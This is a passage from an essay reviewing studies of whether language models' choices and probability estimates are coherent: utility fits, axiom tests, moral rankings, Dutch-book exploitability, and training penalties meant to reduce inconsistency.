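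These results are compatible with a good fit to a utility function, because fitting one is a weaker test. The function for the 500 outcomes gives each its own number, and the number for great happiness need not be higher than the number for mild happiness. The function can also be wrong about many choices and still predict most of them. Suppose a model prefers great happiness to mild happiness, mild happiness to the alligator, and the alligator to great happiness. No utility function fits all three choices, but one that ranks great happiness first, mild happiness second and the alligator third gets two of them right. Ajayi and colleagues checked whether a step's position on the ladder helped to predict choices they had set aside, and it did for about 95% of ladders. GLM-4.5 Base passed this test on 99% of ladders, although only 10.1% of its curves never fell.

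However, the ladder test is so strict that its scores make models look less coherent than they are. A curve has six steps and can fall at any of them. If each step independently had an 8% chance of a fall, only about 61% of curves (0.92⁶) would never fall, which is close to the average score. One changed answer in twenty is enough to count as a fall. A fall also needn't involve a cycle. A model that chooses mild happiness over the alligator 90% of the time and great happiness over it 80% of the time still prefers both to the alligator.

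In another respect the test is lenient, because a flat curve passes. If a model always saves the alligator, however happy the person would be, its curve is zero at every step. That may be perfectly coherent, but it tells us little about whether the model responds to the feature that changes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score in the table, but its curves were notably flat, and only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any model.

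Some of the falls may also come from preferential gaps. A model with a gap between happiness and alligators could pick arbitrarily at each step, perhaps swayed by the wording, and produce an uneven curve without having cyclic preferences.

Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, they averaged 38% for ladders about personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training texts. But these categories contain only three, one and four ladders respectively, too few to support much of a conclusion.

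### Testing the axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the four VNM axioms separately on models including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't.

Some of these tests don't quite measure the axiom they are named after. For completeness, the researchers asked each question in both orders and counted a violation if the answer changed or the model said it couldn't decide. A model with incomplete preferences could pass by always picking the same option. For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a lottery between $30 and $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched only once. An agent that refused any risk of getting $10 would switch only at 100%, so it would seem to pass despite violating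 the axiom. As Andrews points out, continuity places no restriction on preferences over a finite list of options.

The questions about continuity and independence also included an instruction to get as much money as possible. Passing shows that a model can work consistently towards a goal it was given, but not that it has consistent attitudes to risk of its own. However, Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximise average winnings even without this instruction. In Qwen3 4B, the value of money rose almost exactly in proportion to the amount.

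These attitudes were easy to change, though. When the prompt told Qwen3 to pretend to be afraid, it refused nearly every gamble and broke the axioms slightly more often. So a utility function that describes a model well under one prompt may describe it badly under another, even if its answers under each prompt are fairly consistent.

In the same study, all the models tested would pay more for an object than they would ask to sell it, whereas people usually do the reverse. A trader could apparently exploit this. If a model would pay up to $12 for a mug and would sell the same mug for $10, someone could sell it the mug for $12, buy it back for $10, and keep $2. The researchers asked for the two prices in separate questions, so a model that saw both offers together might refuse.

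Models can do much better on simpler tests. In 2023, as Andrews recounts, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods and applied Afriat's test for a utility function. On average, shrinking the budgets by less than 0.3% removed every contradiction, a better result than people got in comparable experiments. But with only two goods and few budgets, there were few opportunities for contradictions. Wen later found that telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert, such as an economist, made it much less consistent.

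### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for consistent rankings in models' moral choices. It tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. The study showed each model two short descriptions of wrongs at a time and asked which was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. The study used six sets of descriptions, from more to less severe, and showed each pair in both orders. This gave 60 collections of choices, each covering all 21 pairs of principles.

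In 36 of the 60 collections, the answers that the model gave more than half the time fitted a single ranking of the seven wrongs. Random choices would fit a ranking in only about one in 400 collections. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight collections, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

The rankings also depended on the order of the options. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of every pair changed the model's ranking or the way its choices failed to form one. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. The order in which two descriptions appear is no reason to judge them differently, although it may make sense to rank principles differently when the cases are more serious.

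When the researchers averaged each model's answers over its twelve collections, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and these four rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate collections.

An illustrative example shows how averaging can create a ranking from cycles. The table gives the probability that a model makes each choice.

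| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 55% |

In the original order, the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reversing the order reverses all three preferences. Both sets of preferences are circular, but the averages rank A above B above C.

This is a reason to be cautious about the fitted utility functions in *Utility Engineering*, which also rest on averages over both orders of the options. Averaging is sensible if a model has stable preferences and a separate habit of favouring the first option. Wasson and colleagues show that we have to check this first, because the averages can form a ranking even when the model's individual answers don't. They leave open whether reasoning would make moral choices more consistent.

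### How much a bettor could win

Researchers have tested whether newer models' stated probabilities are consistent enough to avoid a Dutch book. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, predicted that language models would be open to Dutch books because they can give different probabilities to sentences that mean the same thing. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes this fault from giving an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, and from giving probabilities that don't add up correctly.

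A bettor who finds a Dutch book can win any amount by raising the stakes, so Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compared models by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a company's shares. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked in a separate conversation how likely each event was. They did this for 100 combinations of company and date.

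In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a share price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one. The last number should be the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. A bettor can buy two bets, one that pays a third of a dollar if the price falls slightly and one that pays the same if it rises slightly, and sell a bet that pays a third of a dollar if either happens. At the model's odds, the two purchases cost about 26.1 cents and the sale brings in about 27.2 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps about 1.1 cents whatever the price does.

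This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Raising the first two by about 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the contradiction, and any other fix would change at least one of them by at least that much. In general, the guaranteed profit per dollar staked is the smallest amount x such that the probabilities can all be made coherent without changing any of them by more than x.

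The average profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The other models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell in between. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones, but accuracy varied much less than coherence did. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow has perfectly coherent beliefs.

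Andrews and Sarkar examined GPT-OSS-120B more closely. It gave the same answer 95% of the time when they repeated a question, so random variation was not the main cause of its contradictions. Unrelated remarks made the contradictions worse. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had a measurable effect, and the most disruptive remarks, such as a gut feeling that the probability was 70%, increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. But when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one conversation instead of one at a time, the model's probabilities became consistent enough that the profit fell almost to zero.

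Nobody could place these bets, and a model might not accept them. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that models in a betting market often did not bet in the direction their beliefs implied. The models also changed their beliefs by the wrong amount when they received new evidence. In some models, the new probability differed by an average of up to 30% from what their earlier beliefs required. Both problems affected even models that were accurate or well calibrated.

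When a language model's bets don't match its stated probabilities, a Dutch book based on those probabilities may fail, because the model won't reliably trade at the prices they imply. But a model that assigns an event a 70% probability and bets against it at even odds has an expected loss by its own estimate, and someone can exploit that with a single bet instead of a carefully constructed series of offers.

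### Whether predicting words makes a model exploitable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of progress will fully solve these problems, because language models choose the most likely description of an action instead of the action with the highest expected value.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
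| C, B, A | 20% |

The rankings work like voters in a majority vote. Asked to choose between A and B, the model answers "A" with a probability of 60%, because the first and third rankings put A higher. Likewise, it chooses B over C and C over A with a probability of 60% each. A model that always gives the most likely answer therefore chooses in a circle and will pay for each swap.

Goldstein constructs a Dutch book in a similar way. A and B can't both happen, and the model has three hypotheses about their chances.

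| Probability of the hypothesis | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model will price a bet that pays $100 at $30 if the bet is on A and $40 if it is on B, following the most likely hypothesis. But it will price a bet on "A or B" at $30, because the other two hypotheses both give that price and have a combined probability of 60%. If it buys the first two bets and sells the third at these prices, it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and get prices of $21, $25 and $46, which are consistent.

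The examples show that a next-word predictor can be exploitable, but the claim of "never" depends on two assumptions. One is that the model is uncertain enough. If it gives a single ranking a probability above one half, its most likely answer to every question follows that ranking, so its answers don't form a cycle. Goldstein expects models to remain uncertain because hedging helps them predict the text they learn from. But Ajayi and colleagues found that models mostly chose the same option nearly every time, and GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its forecasts.

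The other assumption is that a model's answers to different questions all reflect the same set of probabilities over rankings. Wasson and colleagues tested this on their 60 collections of moral choices, and such a set of probabilities could explain only 13 of them. Such probabilities also can't explain a cycle in which the model is confident about every choice. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the probabilities of the three choices can't add up to more than 200%, and at least one must be two thirds or less. If a model makes all three choices 90% of the time, its cycle must have another cause, such as sensitivity to wording.

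Goldstein accepts that a model could escape by giving up this assumption, but thinks doing so might make its predictions much less accurate. That loss of accuracy may matter little for a model that reasons before it answers. It could write down the three hypotheses, calculate the average, and then answer "$21" with near certainty. Producing one word at a time doesn't prevent this, and developers can reward a model for reaching the right price instead of for imitating text.

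The argument also applies mainly to separate conversations, as Goldstein acknowledges. Within one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and make the next one consistent with them. This fits what happened when GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events at once. To exploit the difference, a trader would have to keep the model from seeing its past trades, but a company using a model to manage money could give it a record of them.

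At most, then, the argument gives us a reason to expect some remaining inconsistency across conversations, but we can't infer from it how much. All the models in *Dutch Books for Language Models* produce text word by word, yet the profit a bettor could guarantee was about a hundred times larger for the worst model than for the best.

### What training changes

Whether training makes models more coherent depends on what "coherent" means, as a 2026 dispute over an Anthropic paper showed. *The Hot Mess of AI* measured incoherence as the share of a model's errors that comes from random variation between attempts rather than from consistent bias. Critics objected that a different kind of coherence matters for whether an AI pursues a goal. Under the paper's measure, a model that always gave the same circular answers would count as fully coherent, while a model with one clear goal might count as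 incoherent because its mistakes varied between attempts.

Much of the apparent effect of training on the ladder test may come from the scoring method. GLM-4.5 Base was trained only to predict text, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid was also trained to follow instructions and give good answers. Only 10.1% of the base model's curves never fell, compared with 79.5% of the hybrid's when it ran without reasoning. But Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to the two answers instead of by counting its choices, so even a tiny dip could count as a fall. By a measure that tolerates small dips, the base model's curves were about as orderly as the hybrid's.

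A model trained to forecast provides clearer evidence. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, rewarded Qwen3 8B for accurate forecasts and then tested whether its forecasts were consistent. The training did not directly reward consistency, but a measure of how far a bettor could exploit contradictions in the forecasts fell by 15% overall. It fell by 75% on questions about whether two events would both happen, and by 33% on questions that asked the same thing in different words. The model got worse on some other checks, particularly on whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%.

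The tests come from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which also describes an attempt to repair forecasts directly. The researchers asked a model several related questions, then adjusted its answers so that a bettor couldn't profit from contradictions between them. This made the forecasts more consistent on the kind of question repaired, but it didn't reliably make them more consistent on other kinds or more accurate. Coherent models do tend to be more accurate, but this may be because better forecasting produces both coherence and accuracy, so we can't assume that removing a model's contradictions will improve its forecasts.

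A repair applied after a model has answered doesn't change the model, so the model can't learn from it. Models can learn from training, and Andrews cites several other cases where it helped. For example, Qiu and colleagues trained models on the predictions of a program that updates its beliefs correctly. The models became much better at updating their own beliefs, and the improvement extended to new tasks.

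Besides a training penalty for Dutch books, Andrews proposes one for choices between goods and one for choices between investments whose returns depend on uncertain events. The penalty for goods is the fraction by which the model's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions in its choices disappeared. The penalty for investments is zero only if one set of probabilities and one risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function explain all the choices. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes limits on Dutch books as a training objective.

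These penalties have the advantage that they can be computed without knowing the right answers. According to the theorems behind them, a model's penalty is zero exactly when its answers fit some set of probabilities or some utility function. No further test of the same answers could then find an inconsistency, although new questions could. The proposal does not yet show how well consistency learned from artificial shopping problems would carry over to ordinary work.

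The penalties don't determine the model's goal. A model that spent every budget on paperclips could pass the test for goods, and a forecaster that was certain of something absurd could pass the test for probabilities. A model trained only on these penalties might learn such a rule because it is an easy way to stay consistent. Developers therefore need other training signals to set its goal. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to situations outside the training examples.
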